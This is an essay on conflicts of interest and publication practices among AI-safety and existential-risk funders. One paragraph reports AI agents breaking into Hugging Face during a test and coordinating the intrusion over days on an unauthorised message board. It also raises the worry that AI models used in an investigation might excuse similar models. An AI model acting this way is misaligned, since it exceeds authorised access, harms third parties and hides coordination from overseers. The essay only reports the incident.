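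Strict separation can also remove useful knowledge from policymaking. People who have studied accident reports are often the best at explaining to a committee why a draft rule would miss the most dangerous accidents. A funder could let them answer the committee's questions and leave the campaign for votes to others. It could also ask them to publish any draft wording they supply. If RAND had published the drafts it gave the White House in 2023, critics could have compared them with the final order instead of relying on leaks.

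## What conflicts of interest arise, and how are they handled?

A conflict of interest is a personal, professional or financial tie that could bias a decision about a grant, whether or not it does. For example, a grantmaker who approved money for a policy briefing may share a house with the person giving the briefing. The official being briefed can ask who paid for it, but is unlikely to learn about that tie. In existential-risk funding, some ties come from friendship and shared work. Others arise because advisers compete for the same money, or because donors own part of the AI companies that their grantees study.

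### Housemates and the OpenAI grant

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy disclosed on its grant page that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

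None of this shows that the grant was a mistake. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted influence over how OpenAI handled safety, and someone who knew the researchers well could judge better than a stranger whether they would listen. But an outsider can't tell whether Open Philanthropy would have given $30 million to strangers with the same plan. A second opinion from a colleague would not have helped much, since they would have been reviewing their boss's decision.

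Open Philanthropy wrote in an essay that it did not "put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest". It hired people with strong connections in a field, who were often friends with the best candidates for grants, and it thought the drawbacks of avoiding such situations too strictly would be too great. The essay was later quoted in the discussion of a draft *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy*, which Habryka posted for comment in February 2020. According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy had by then also stopped disclosing most conflicts because of the drawbacks of disclosure. It might therefore have made another grant like the one to OpenAI without publicly noting the conflict.

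### Advisers who want the same money

In the second half of 2021 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away $9.6 million on the advice of several recommenders. One of them was Habryka, whose own organisation, Lightcone, was among the grantees. The recommenders had declared their conflicts at the start and voted on them. Anyone with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not direct money to it, though the other recommenders still could.

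This rule stops recommenders from funding themselves, but they still have an interest in how the others spend their money. Suppose two recommenders have $1 million each, and the first runs an institute that wants $1 million. The second's first choice is a $1 million training programme, and their second choice is the institute. If the first truthfully says they prefer some third project, the second pays for the whole training programme and the institute gets nothing. If the first pretends to favour the training programme, they pay $500,000 each, and the second's other $500,000 goes to the institute without the first having broken the rule.

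There is no sign that anyone did this in 2021, and one recommender thought that everybody had tried to cooperate. The same recommender noticed a subtler incentive for applicants, who did best if they associated with insiders but not closely enough for the insiders to have to recuse themselves.

Outside advisers can have similar conflicts of interest. Suppose Coefficient asks the head of a policy institute about the two researchers who want to advise Congress on AI accidents. If the institute advises the same committee, its head could remove a competitor by giving a bad reference. If the institute also depends on Coefficient's money, its head may hesitate to contradict what Coefficient's staff seem to think. A guideline in the LTFF's draft suggested that fund managers consider disclosing when a group close to them competed with an applicant for donations. The guideline didn't cover outside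 experts, although an objection from one could be enough to block a policy grant.

### Donors with shares in AI companies

The best-known donors to existential-risk work were also early investors in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's announcement, Tallinn led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. The announcement did not include the size of either man's stake.

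Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling them, according to a New York Times report quoted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. The shares would now be worth billions of dollars. Moskovitz had also been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board.

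The transfer removes the couple's personal gain, but the nonprofit still has more to give away if Anthropic does well. Because the nonprofit's name is secret, a group that criticises Anthropic cannot know whether its next grant might depend on Anthropic's share price. Moskovitz told the newspaper that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down and stop racing, which is some evidence that owning the shares did not make him loyal to the company.

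Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 gave a market price to much larger promises. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reported that the company sold shares at $83 each and that they closed at $87.64 on 23 November. At that price, the promises look like this:

| Source | Approximate value | Who chooses the recipients | Earliest large gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic, which owns the fund | No timetable yet |
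| Shares pledged by employees | $21 billion | The employees | Mostly spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $49 billion | Follows the employees' pledges | Depends on the pledges |
| The seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $118 billion | The co-founders | Some shares from about spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The news site TechCrunch estimated the employees' and matching figures, which are adjusted here for the later price. The founders' pledge is the least certain, because Anthropic called it voluntary and revocable in its filing for the listing, and the founders have not decided who will receive the money. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that even after the listing, many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring.

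Only part of this money will go to existential risk, but it creates a conflict of interest before anyone receives it. A research group that hopes for a founder's support in 2027 has a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic in 2026, even if the founder threatens no one and doesn't know the group exists.

The sums are also far larger than an ordinary grant. Excluding the founders' pledge, the shares are worth about $144 billion. A safety law that took 1% off Anthropic's share price would cut this by $1.4 billion, nearly 3,000 times the $500,000 that the two researchers want. A donor who cares mainly about preventing catastrophe should accept that loss if the law works, but the loss gives people who already doubt the law another reason to keep doubting it. The 80% fall that Chen worries about would reduce the $144 billion to $29 billion.

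According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company's own fund starts with 5% of the shares, and the board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the value rose by half and the board added the full 2%, the fund would own 7% of a company worth 1.5 times as much, making its stake worth 2.1 times as much as before. Because the fund can grow faster than the company, anyone who expects grants from it has an unusually strong interest in the company's growth.

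Anthropic promises not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but it can still fund political work with other money. Canelakes notes that the company gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. The promise also would not stop the fund from supporting researchers who study Anthropic.

Gifts from Anthropic employees are less independent of the company than they look. Anthropic matches longer-serving employees' gifts three for one, so if one gives 100 shares to an AI safety group, the company adds 300. About half the staff take part. The group could describe all 400 shares as support from an individual who cares about safety, although three-quarters of them came from Anthropic.

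### Who investigates the investigators' funders?

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Two METR staff and a Redwood contractor produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

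Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient, whose main donors had backed Anthropic. Damage to OpenAI could help Anthropic, so a suspicious reader might expect Redwood to be too harsh. But OpenAI chose the investigators, who may be too lenient if they hope to be invited again. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, adds that the team used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's own models, equal to only about 1% of Coefficient's grant. The researchers warned that using these models could weaken the investigation. This reliance seems more worrying than the money, since a model might miss or excuse misbehaviour by a similar model.

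These conflicts could bias the investigators in opposite directions, but the biases would not necessarily cancel out. It is more reassuring that the investigators published findings that were probably unwelcome to OpenAI, including that its agents coordinated a hack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Another group could check their work if OpenAI gave it the same records, which would make the investigators' own independence less important.

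Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on their valuations. This was not obviously true of Redwood, because Coefficient made its grant to Redwood a year before the listing and Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook. It could become true of the next dozen such groups if AI company staff fund them. These watchdogs would then have the most money when investors were most enthusiastic about AI, and might have to lay off staff after a crash, when struggling companies could be tempted to cut safety spending.

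### What the rules require

The funders differ most in what they tell the public.

| Funder | What people must declare | Who steps aside | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF (2020 draft) | Partners, family, housemates, close friends and significant joint projects | Partners, recent ex-partners, close family and people tied to the applicant's organisation | Many of the milder conflicts, if the fund makes the grant |
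| Coefficient (2025 summary) | Relationships and financial interests that may overlap with their grants | Whoever the legal team decides | How the policy works |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (2021 round) | Any conflict with an applicant | The recommender concerned, for that applicant only | The names of recommenders who agreed to be public |

The *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy* was unusually exact. Managers had to recuse themselves if they were in a romantic relationship with an applicant or had been within the past year. If the relationship had ended earlier, they only had to disclose it publicly, and only if it had been substantial, which the draft tentatively defined as more than three dates or longer than two weeks. Sharing a house with an applicant also required public disclosure but not recusal. Managers had to tell colleagues about close friends, meaning people they spent about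 four hours a month with, but not about ordinary friends. They also had to tell colleagues about joint projects that took more than 50 hours or put at least $10,000 at stake.

A separate draft policy from the fund's parent charity covered managers' own organisations, including any that had employed them in the past 12 months. Managers could not propose or argue for grants to these organisations, but they could answer questions neutrally and argue against a grant.

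The LTFF generally did not plan to publish recusals, so a donor might learn that one manager shared a house with a grantee, but not that another was the grantee's partner and had stepped aside. This protects people's privacy and makes some sense if stepping aside removes the manager's influence, but donors could not check whether it did.

Open Philanthropy left more to its lawyers. Every grant investigator kept a list of family, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests that might overlap with their work, and updated it at least once a year. The legal team then decided whether the investigator had to tell the other approvers, get an independent reviewer or step aside. Failing to disclose a conflict could count against staff, but disclosing too much never would. Staff also had to report any gift worth over $50 that they could not politely refuse. Open Philanthropy's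 summary of the policy includes no commitment to publish the conflicts behind particular grants. The *Conflict of Interest Policy* issued under its new name, Coefficient Giving, opens in almost the same words as the summary.

After Anthropic's listing, the rules on staff investments may matter more than the rules on gifts. Open Philanthropy banned staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list and from trading on important non-public information. Without these rules, a grantmaker who heard from a grantee that an Anthropic model had failed a safety test could sell shares before the news came out. The summary covers staff investments but not those of donors, who may have far more at stake.

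Lightcone Commons relies more on donors' own judgement, giving them access to all applications and almost all evaluations before they commit any money. It pays evaluators 2% of the money that donors let them direct, so an evaluator trusted with $2 million earns $40,000. This rewards evaluators for pleasing donors, though not for favouring any particular applicant. If half the donors own Anthropic shares, an evaluator who recommends harsh critics of Anthropic may lose income.

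The platform has another built-in conflict, because Habryka runs it and was also an LTFF manager when the fund decided to send most of its remaining money there. Lightcone waived its usual 5% fee on that money to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The fee would have been about $100,000 on roughly $2 million.

### When the person with the conflict knows most

Several readers of the LTFF's draft thought it too lax. One wanted managers to recuse themselves from decisions about close friends and active collaborators as well as partners. Another pointed out that the remaining managers could still vote, and that the recused manager could tell them what they needed to know.

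Habryka replied that usually only one or two managers knew enough to judge a project, and they were also the most likely to have a conflict. The managers could spend at most about an hour together on each grant, which was too little time for one of them to pass on everything they knew. He thought that grants tended not to be made when the expert stepped aside, so frequent recusals would penalise applicants who got to know grantmakers, as well as grantmakers who got to know the field.

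A hypothetical example shows when he would be right. Half of the applications are good. A friend of the applicants approves 95% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones. A stranger with an hour for the review approves 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones.

| Who decides | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Share of grants that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend | 95% | 50% | 66% |
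| The stranger | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Both must approve | 57% | 20% | 74% |

A larger share of the biased friend's grants are good than of the ignorant stranger's, but this would reverse if the friend approved more than about 63% of the bad projects. Requiring both to approve gives the highest share of good grants, 74%, but rejects 43% of the good projects. The 74% figure assumes that the stranger does not simply repeat the friend's view.

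A second assessor is therefore useful only if they have enough time to form a separate view, and that time is much easier to justify for large grants. At $100 an hour, 100 hours of independent work would cost $10,000, which is 0.03% of the 2017 grant to OpenAI but 29% of the LTFF's average grant in 2022–23. So Habryka's argument is a decent excuse for a small fund to rely on people with conflicts, but hardly any excuse for a large one.

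Recusal is also less disruptive when many people are judging. If one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's twelve recommenders steps aside, the other eleven can still fund the project. At a fund where one person does most of the research on each grant, that person's recusal may leave nobody who understands the grant.

Disclosure takes the least time and keeps the expert involved, but it works only if somebody acts on it. LTFF donors could stop giving if they disliked what they read. One commenter compared the fund to a public company, whose many small shareholders depend on published information, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) to a private one, whose few owners can ask for it directly. The comparison is a good argument for requiring more disclosure from funds that take public donations. It is a less convincing defence of Coefficient's silence now that Coefficient advises many donors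 and funds groups that try to change laws.

Disclosure can also deter applicants, since someone who doesn't want a former relationship with a grantmaker made public might decide not to apply. In that case, it seems better for the grantmaker to recuse themselves privately. Business ties, shared board seats and investments are less intimate, so funders could publish those without much harm.

Outside reviewers may compete with the applicants, especially in policy work. Reviewers from other fields have fewer ties but may also know less. For example, a former aviation regulator who does not depend on any AI safety funder could assess the researchers' accident-reporting plan, but not whether it would prevent an AI catastrophe. A funder could ask the regulator only about how the reporting would work.

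### Secret regrantors at the FTX Future Fund

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which got its money from FTX's founders, gave selected individuals budgets to make grants to others. It kept the identities of these individuals, called regrantors, private. The programme ended when FTX collapsed that November.

Young (2026) reopened the subject in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* because grantmaking seemed to be entering a similarly freewheeling period. Young had heard that some groups of friends put on a performance for regrantors, and that at least one regrantor had funded people they found attractive. These stories are second-hand and include no names or amounts, so they can't show how common the problem was.

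The secrecy was meant to stop people from treating regrantors differently. Austin Chen of Manifund respected that reason but suspected that secrecy had not really worked, and his platform names its own regrantors. If the stories about friends are true, the people best placed to flatter regrantors already knew who they were, and secrecy mostly kept the names from strangers, who could neither apply to the right person nor notice a conflict. Naming regrantors may bring them more unwanted attention, but it gives outsiders the same chance to approach them as friends have.

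Chen thought the regrantors' bigger mistakes were failing to fund good projects. A strict conflict-of-interest rule could have led them to miss more. Regranting is attractive because one person can act quickly on knowledge that no committee has, and much of that knowledge is about people they know. A modest rule might let regrantors fund friends up to, say, $20,000 if they publish the connection, and require a second signature above that.

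Young wanted stronger reporting of conflicts at Lightcone Commons, and suggested prediction markets on whether each evaluator would fail to declare an important conflict. The odds might warn donors about an evaluator early, but they could also publicise gossip, and an evaluator's rivals could bet too. Chen preferred some kind of court for the AI safety community that would publish its reasoning.

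Young also argued that Coefficient should have set aside money to investigate both Sam Bankman-Fried, the FTX founder, and its own donors, Moskovitz and Tuna. Investigators might still go easy on the people who pay them. Coefficient could reduce this risk by paying the whole sum in advance to an organisation it does not otherwise fund, and giving up any right to see the findings before publication.

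### Does the field fund itself?

Jacobin accuses effective altruists of increasingly funding each other, an accusation based mainly on Coefficient's spending. Coefficient made roughly $840 million in grants in 2025, with nearly $490 million going to long-term and existential risk and about $150 million to global health and development.

Those figures come from a public database of grants and amount to 58% and 18% of the total it records. Berger put the 2025 total at over $1 billion, so the database seems to have missed at least $160 million. If the total was exactly $1 billion, long-term risk received between 49% and 65% of it, depending on where the missing money went. So Jacobin is right that long-term risk was a very large part of Coefficient's giving in 2025, and probably the largest.

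The word "increasingly" fits 2026 less well. Pollard reports that in July Coefficient increased its support for GiveWell, which mainly backs health programmes in poor countries, to $1 billion. That is about half of what Coefficient expected to give in 2026.

The figures also don't show whether the money went to effective altruists. A grant to RAND counts as spending on existential risk, although RAND is not an effective altruist organisation, while a grant to a malaria charity does not, even if an effective altruist runs it. Anthropic's market value measures what investors expect to earn and is a poor guide to how much anyone spends on making AI safe. It therefore gives little support to Jacobin's further argument that a cause with a $1.5 trillion company behind it cannot be neglected.

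The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2021 round is better evidence for the charge. By one recommender's count, most of the money went to groups that openly identified with effective altruism, or to Lightcone, although the fund had no formal link to the movement. The recommenders mostly thought in the movement's terms and knew many of the applicants. This can happen without anyone breaking a conflict rule, because those rules cover ties between two people, not a whole group with the same friends and assumptions.

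A high share for insiders could still reflect merit, since few other people were working on these risks in 2021. Coefficient could test this by publishing how often it funded applicants with and without ties to its staff, comparing those with similar records and plans. Its grant investigators already list their relationships each year, which would provide much of the information needed.

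## Should funders publish their criteria?

Outsiders could check for favouritism more easily if funders published more. A funder could publish its criteria, any higher bar for particular applicants, its reasons for each decision, or a list of its grants, and it may publish one of these while keeping the others private. Criteria take a few days to write and identify nobody, whereas explaining every refusal takes time for each application and may reveal a referee's identity.

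By 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had been publishing reports on its grants for years, so Hilton could search them for policy grants. Its staff had told Hilton privately that policy work faced a higher bar. Most people learned of that bar, and of the one for organisations, only when Bergal replied to weeatquince's post. Until then, the fund's public messages had suggested that it welcomed policy work. Its website invited "policy analysis" and "advocacy", and as late as December 2021 an EA Funds employee wrote that the fund would be excited to consider grants related to policy and politics. Habryka pointed out that the website did not list policy advocacy, and Hilton answered that a casual reader would think it did.

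Other funders have different gaps in what they publish. Coefficient Giving published its criteria for AI governance along with its higher standard for general support, but those criteria do not mention its separate bar for 501(c)(4) groups. Its databases include the vast majority of its grants, according to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) found that Longview had no defined bar to publish in late 2023.

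| Funder | Criteria | Higher bar | Reasons for decisions | List of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF (2022–23) | A scale and a threshold, but no list of what earned points | Known mainly from a forum reply | Reports on many grants; feedback to some refused applicants | Most, except where grantees wanted secrecy |
| Coefficient (2025–26) | Six for AI governance, without weights | Public for general support, private for 501(c)(4) groups | Short grant summaries until mid-2025; few explanations of early refusals | The vast majority |
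| Longview (2023–25) | Nine questions | None defined | Full reports for donors, thinner ones for the public | Public for the Emerging Challenges Fund |

### What five funders told the Center for AI Policy

Four volunteers with no political experience started the Center for AI Policy in June 2023. They wanted Congress to require safety audits of the most advanced AI systems. The group's 501(c)(4) status let it lobby without limit and endorse candidates. In a last appeal for money in 2025, its director, Jason Green-Lowe, reported 406 meetings with congressional offices, 46 appearances in the mainstream press and three offices that had accepted the centre's edits to their bills. None of those bills passed. The centre soon ran out of money and stopped work.

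Most of what is known about the refusals comes from Green-Lowe, who published several of the funders' emails. In the most informative one, Open Philanthropy praised the centre's thinking on policy and its progress with officials, but doubted its "political aptitudes" and thought its lobbying record, though better than expected, was still not strong enough. The centre therefore did not meet Open Philanthropy's "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups, for which money was scarce because of political sensitivities and unfavourable tax treatment.

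Green-Lowe could not tell from this how high the standard was. The tax disadvantage alone would have justified asking for about 59% more good per dollar in 2025. If political sensitivity also counted heavily, the requirement might have been three times as much, or ten. Open Philanthropy added that an ordinary charity could do the things the centre did best, which was useful advice but came two years late. A charity that spends $1 million a year, roughly the centre's average, may use up to $175,000 of it for lobbying, although it could not have endorsed two congressional candidates as the centre did.

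The other funders explained less. Longview thought the centre was doing good work but had found more promising AI policy projects than its donors could support. Macroscopic Ventures consulted some advisers and decided against a grant. The LTFF sent a standard refusal in March 2024, saying it had too many applications to give feedback. Green-Lowe approached its managers individually. One thought political advocacy was unpromising in general, and another did not know enough about the centre to have a view. A third feared that the centre was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that might kill everyone, and that it would give up honesty to gain influence. Green-Lowe sent him three articles in which the centre wrote bluntly about extinction, and got no direct answer.

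The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders gave anonymous comments and took one round of questions. One recommender had seen more excellent US policy groups than there was money to fund. Others thought rival groups had caused more policy changes, but did not name the changes.

Green-Lowe sent all five funders his account a week before he published it. Several people corrected details, but he kept his main complaint, that the funders judged most AI governance applications without formal criteria. A public advocate with more than 15 years' experience had a similar complaint, telling him that Open Philanthropy had negotiated for weeks over a communications project and then refused it without a detailed explanation.

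The funders may still have been right about the centre. An account of its closure listed hiring mistakes among the causes, and many of the original volunteers had left soon after the first professionals arrived. Green-Lowe conceded that even an unwelcome group can usually get a meeting or two with junior staff, so the centre's 406 meetings are weak evidence. His report that senior staff often asked the centre for advice is better evidence. But naming the three offices that took its edits would have breached Washington's norms, so a donor would have had to trust him or ask around.

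One commenter argued that outsiders seldom know whether a group has offended people or made unrealistic proposals, so they should treat refusals by several funders as evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends on facts that the funders kept private. If each funder refuses 60% of good groups and 90% of weak ones, five independent refusals are about 7.6 times as likely for a weak group as for a good one. If all five funders relied on the same few people in Washington, the ratio could be as low as 1.5. If they refused mainly because of the centre's tax status, it would be close to 1. Green-Lowe replied that he would probably have accepted the funders' judgement if anyone had told him whom he had offended or what was unrealistic.

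### What people could do with published standards

Green-Lowe wrote that if he had known donors' expectations in 2023, he might have turned the work down or redirected it, and that clear communication could have saved the movement $2 million. That is probably too strong, since Open Philanthropy refused the centre funding partly because other advocacy groups had improved by 2025, which nobody could have put into criteria two years earlier. But if Open Philanthropy already held 501(c)(4) groups to a much higher bar in 2023, it could have told founders so in one sentence on its website before they chose a legal form.

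Applicants seem to want this information. In the homelessness grant competitions that Green-Lowe had helped to run, people drove for an hour to hear how to win, and the organisers later published every score. According to *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a shared public database of projects seeking money, AI safety applicants answer the same questions on slightly different forms for five funders. Hilton advised policy applicants to stop applying to the LTFF and try the Survival and Flourishing Fund or the Future of Life Institute instead. The LTFF could have saved these applicants the effort by publishing its criteria.

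A public standard can also put off people who ought to apply. After the LTFF published examples of grants it would make at different budgets, one reader said the list had made them think it was a bad idea to fund their own work. That conclusion may have been sensible, or it may have meant that worthwhile work was lost. Another reader wanted a similar list for community projects, to rule out those that were not worthwhile.

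Other donors need to know which work lacks funding. Hilton worried that these donors were holding back from policy work because they assumed the LTFF was covering it. In its email to the centre, Open Philanthropy mentioned that several advocacy groups were doing great work and that there were not enough donors to fund them all. That information would have been very useful to someone with personal money to give, but Open Philanthropy sent it to a group that needed money.

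Publication also lets people look for bias. In the discussion under *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, someone asked for examples of right-of-centre policy work that Open Philanthropy had funded. One answer was a Norwegian think tank, which did not satisfy a reader interested in US politics. That reader then asked a language model about the list of all Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants. A list of grants allows this kind of check, but people cannot tell from it whether the funder turned conservative groups away or hardly any applied.

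People can also argue with a standard once they know about it. Within days of Bergal's reply in 2022, Moss had challenged each of her reasons, and Bergal had explained that she rejected most policy projects because she saw little benefit in them. Applicants could not have learned that from the website. Some had reported feedback that the fund saw serious risks but could not specify them, or that it feared the applicants might succeed and be hard to shut down.

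### How Open Philanthropy became less open

Open Philanthropy used to publish far more. It began inside GiveWell, and *Challenges of Transparency* (Karnofsky, 2014) described openness there as demanding but essential. Writing frankly about a grant meant writing about someone else's organisation, so staff could spend weeks or months negotiating a text. Candidates for GiveWell's top-charities list could often withdraw even after reading the draft, and GiveWell would then publish only that they had declined to take part. Karnofsky thought the effort worthwhile because drafting exposed mistakes, readers could check any claim that looked odd, and new donors had little else to learn from.

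Open Philanthropy normally explained most grants in depth until September 2016, according to its *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant*. Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, wrote that the reasons for grants had become too complicated to explain without a lot of work. Two blog posts on why AI risk was a good cause had taken him more than 70 hours and still gave only an outline. General readers offered few useful criticisms, and most of the good ones came from specialists. In policy work, a detailed explanation could also help opponents anticipate a grantee's next move. Open Philanthropy began to avoid the word "transparency" because it suggested completeness.

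Karnofsky wrote in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* (2017) that he had at first believed foundations were unusually well placed to raise the level of public discussion, because they do not answer to the public and so risk less by speaking frankly. Over time he came to see smaller benefits and greater drawbacks in taking part in public discussion, and the small benefits surprised him most.

Open Philanthropy continued to publish short summaries of most grants until mid-2025. *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* describes how staff considered whether to publish each summary and sometimes let the grantee review the text or delay publication. In November 2025, the organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that "radical transparency didn't scale well" and that openness is now one value among several. Each fund now has its own list of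 grants, so readers have to combine the lists to see every grant.

Karnofsky gives good reasons for not explaining every grant, and sometimes for not naming a grantee, but they hardly apply to criteria. Coefficient was publishing its six criteria for AI governance at about the time it stopped publishing grant summaries. His preference for specialist critics also has a weakness in a field with one dominant funder, because many specialists hope for its money. Green-Lowe published his harshest criticism when his organisation was closing and had little to lose.

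### What the costs apply to

Feedback takes a lot of time because each application needs its own, whereas a page of criteria can be written once and revised occasionally. The LTFF received 878 applications in the year to March 2023 and funded 263. Spending half an hour on feedback for each of the other 615 would have taken about 308 hours, or nearly eight weeks of full-time work, and most of the fund's managers had other jobs.

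Funders also worry that applicants will write whatever the criteria reward. The Long-Term Future Fund asked readers not to tailor applications to its sample grants because it thought a project's success depended on the applicant's own interest in it. The worry is reasonable if a funder announces a favourite topic. It is less serious if the funder asks policy applicants to find a sponsor from each party or plan for likely harms, because these steps can help a project even if the applicant takes them only to get the grant.

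A published threshold can soon mislead, since the LTFF raised its own twice in less than a year. Longview told Townsend that setting a bar and keeping it current would take time away from finding and assessing grants. Because it had few grants to compare, it could rank them against each other instead, and Townsend came to think this might be right. A funder in that position can still publish how it ranks projects and whether policy work must meet any extra conditions.

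A funder has reason to withhold parts of a decision when it relies on confidential references. If only one former colleague knows that an applicant lied to a senator's office, even a vague explanation may identify that colleague. But the funder can publish how many references it takes, and whether one bad reference is enough to refuse a grant, without exposing anybody.

Policy grantees often have good reasons to stay anonymous. One of the three policy engagement grants that Bergal recalled went to someone who had asked the fund not to report it. Coefficient makes rare exceptions to its publishing rule where publicity would endanger grantees or make their work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal settings. Opponents do use the information they find about funders and grantees. InfluenceWatch, a conservative-run site that profiles political donors and advocacy groups,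 describes Coefficient as a "left-of-center grantmaking coalition", although Coefficient calls itself nonpartisan. A group that hopes to brief Republicans may not want to be named in that profile.

In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, a sponsor of California's SB 53, and sought information about their funding. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Small groups had to find lawyers and respond, whether or not he was involved.

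Keeping a grant off the funder's website cannot protect the grantee from a subpoena, and a grantee with a public list of donors might find it easier to answer whether Musk funds it. Secrecy gives more protection against opponents who only browse public information, but delaying publication may be enough, since a grant that would have revealed a campaign before a vote may reveal nothing useful afterwards. Publishing criteria is safer still, provided the funder leaves out its strategy. OpenAI would gain little from learning that a funder expects policy applicants to have a plan for avoiding harm, but quite a lot from a list of the bills and committees the funder considers most promising.

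### Partial openness

The LTFF's sample grants gave readers a sense of its funding bar without giving them a formula. Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh picked real applications at random from each budget level, then altered and blended them so that nobody could recognise the applicants. Green-Lowe noticed that none of the twenty examples involved direct political advocacy, and concluded that the fund was heavily biased towards research.

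The sample is weaker evidence than he thought. Bergal had recalled three policy engagement grants in one year, and the fund made 263 grants in total in a partly overlapping year. At that rate, twenty grants chosen at random would include no policy engagement about 80% of the time, so the list is almost as likely to come from a fund that rarely supported such work as from one that never did. To show its standard for policy work, a funder would have to deliberately include policy projects in the list, preferably one that barely met the standard and one that narrowly missed it.

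Where managers disagree, each could publish their own priorities, as Green-Lowe suggested. One LTFF manager told Green-Lowe that the manager's own principles were spread over many forum comments and would be tedious to collect. Applicants would find collecting them even harder, since they did not know which manager would read their application. If each of ten managers spent a day writing a page, the work would take two working weeks in total. But Habryka's page might have deterred policy applicants whom Bergal would never have assigned to him, so the fund would also have to tell applicants who was likely to assess them.

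An outside evaluator can sometimes read documents that the public can't. Townsend worked for Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate and recommends where to give. He read Longview's private documents on some of its grants and was impressed by its processes, which nearly always included the case against a grant. The public reports left that case out, which was largely the fault of Giving What We Can, because it had written them. Giving What We Can had also initiated the fund he was evaluating and belonged to the same legal entity as Longview. Townsend disclosed all of this.

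He and a colleague had about ten researcher-days for each funder, including planning, and some of the documents had sensitive details redacted. They saw only one case that Longview had considered thoroughly and then not funded, so they could judge whether its grants looked sensible but not whether it was turning away good policy groups. To test a higher bar, an evaluator needs to see the applications the funder refused. At two hours a file, ten days would be enough to read twenty grants and twenty refusals and report whether the funder had applied its standard consistently, without naming anyone.

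Townsend also thought the LTFF had more room to improve its processes than Longview's fund did, although only the LTFF had a numerical threshold. He recommended both, because he could not tell which would make better use of another dollar.

Manifund has tried to improve the lists of grants. *Announcing Trace* describes its free database of more than 4,500 grants, worth $2.8 billion, made by over 700 funders since 2003. Trace combines funders' own lists with tax filings and recipients' announcements. It also includes guesses, marked as such, for funders that do not report their grants. AI assigns most of the cause labels, and some may be wrong.

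Outside checks can find grants missing from a funder's public database. Manifund found that Coefficient's database did not include its $160 million grant to Resolution, announced in July 2026. Coefficient's main AI fund listed $240.6 million for the year so far, so the missing grant would have raised that total by about two-thirds. Coefficient may still add the grant, since it usually adds grants within a few months.

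Trace can also help a rejected applicant see who received funding. For example, Open Philanthropy's *SeedAI — General Support* records $1,610,178 for a policy group in March 2025, shortly before the Center for AI Policy closed. But neither Trace nor any funder's list includes rejected applications, so a user who finds no advocacy grants from a funder cannot tell whether it rejected such applications or received none.

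### A one-page standard for policy grants

A funder could give policy applicants most of what they need in one page. An invented fund might publish this:

> Policy engagement means planned contact with legislators, officials or their staff, whether or not the law counts it as lobbying. A grant for it needs the same score as a research grant, but two managers must approve it instead of one, because a bad project can damage other groups' relations with officials. Applicants should name the decision they hope to change, show that someone involved in it wants their help, and describe the most likely ways they could do harm. Experience in government helps but is not essential. A 501(c)(4) group should explain why a charity could not do the work. If its donors lose a tax deduction, the managers must also expect it to do at least 54% more good per dollar. The fund usually consults two outside advisers,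 and neither can block a grant alone. It names grantees within six months unless publicity would seriously harm their work. The fund tells applicants who reach the final stage which requirement they failed, but not who commented on them. It adopted this standard in January 2027 and will review it in a year.

The two researchers would learn from this to get a committee's request for help before looking for a retired senator to join their board. The founders of the Center for AI Policy could have seen that they needed a reason for not starting as a charity. Someone like Moss, who thinks funders exaggerate the risks, could attack the second approval and the reason given for it. The page doesn't list favoured bills, because listing them would help opponents, or give a minimum score, because it might be out of date by the next round.
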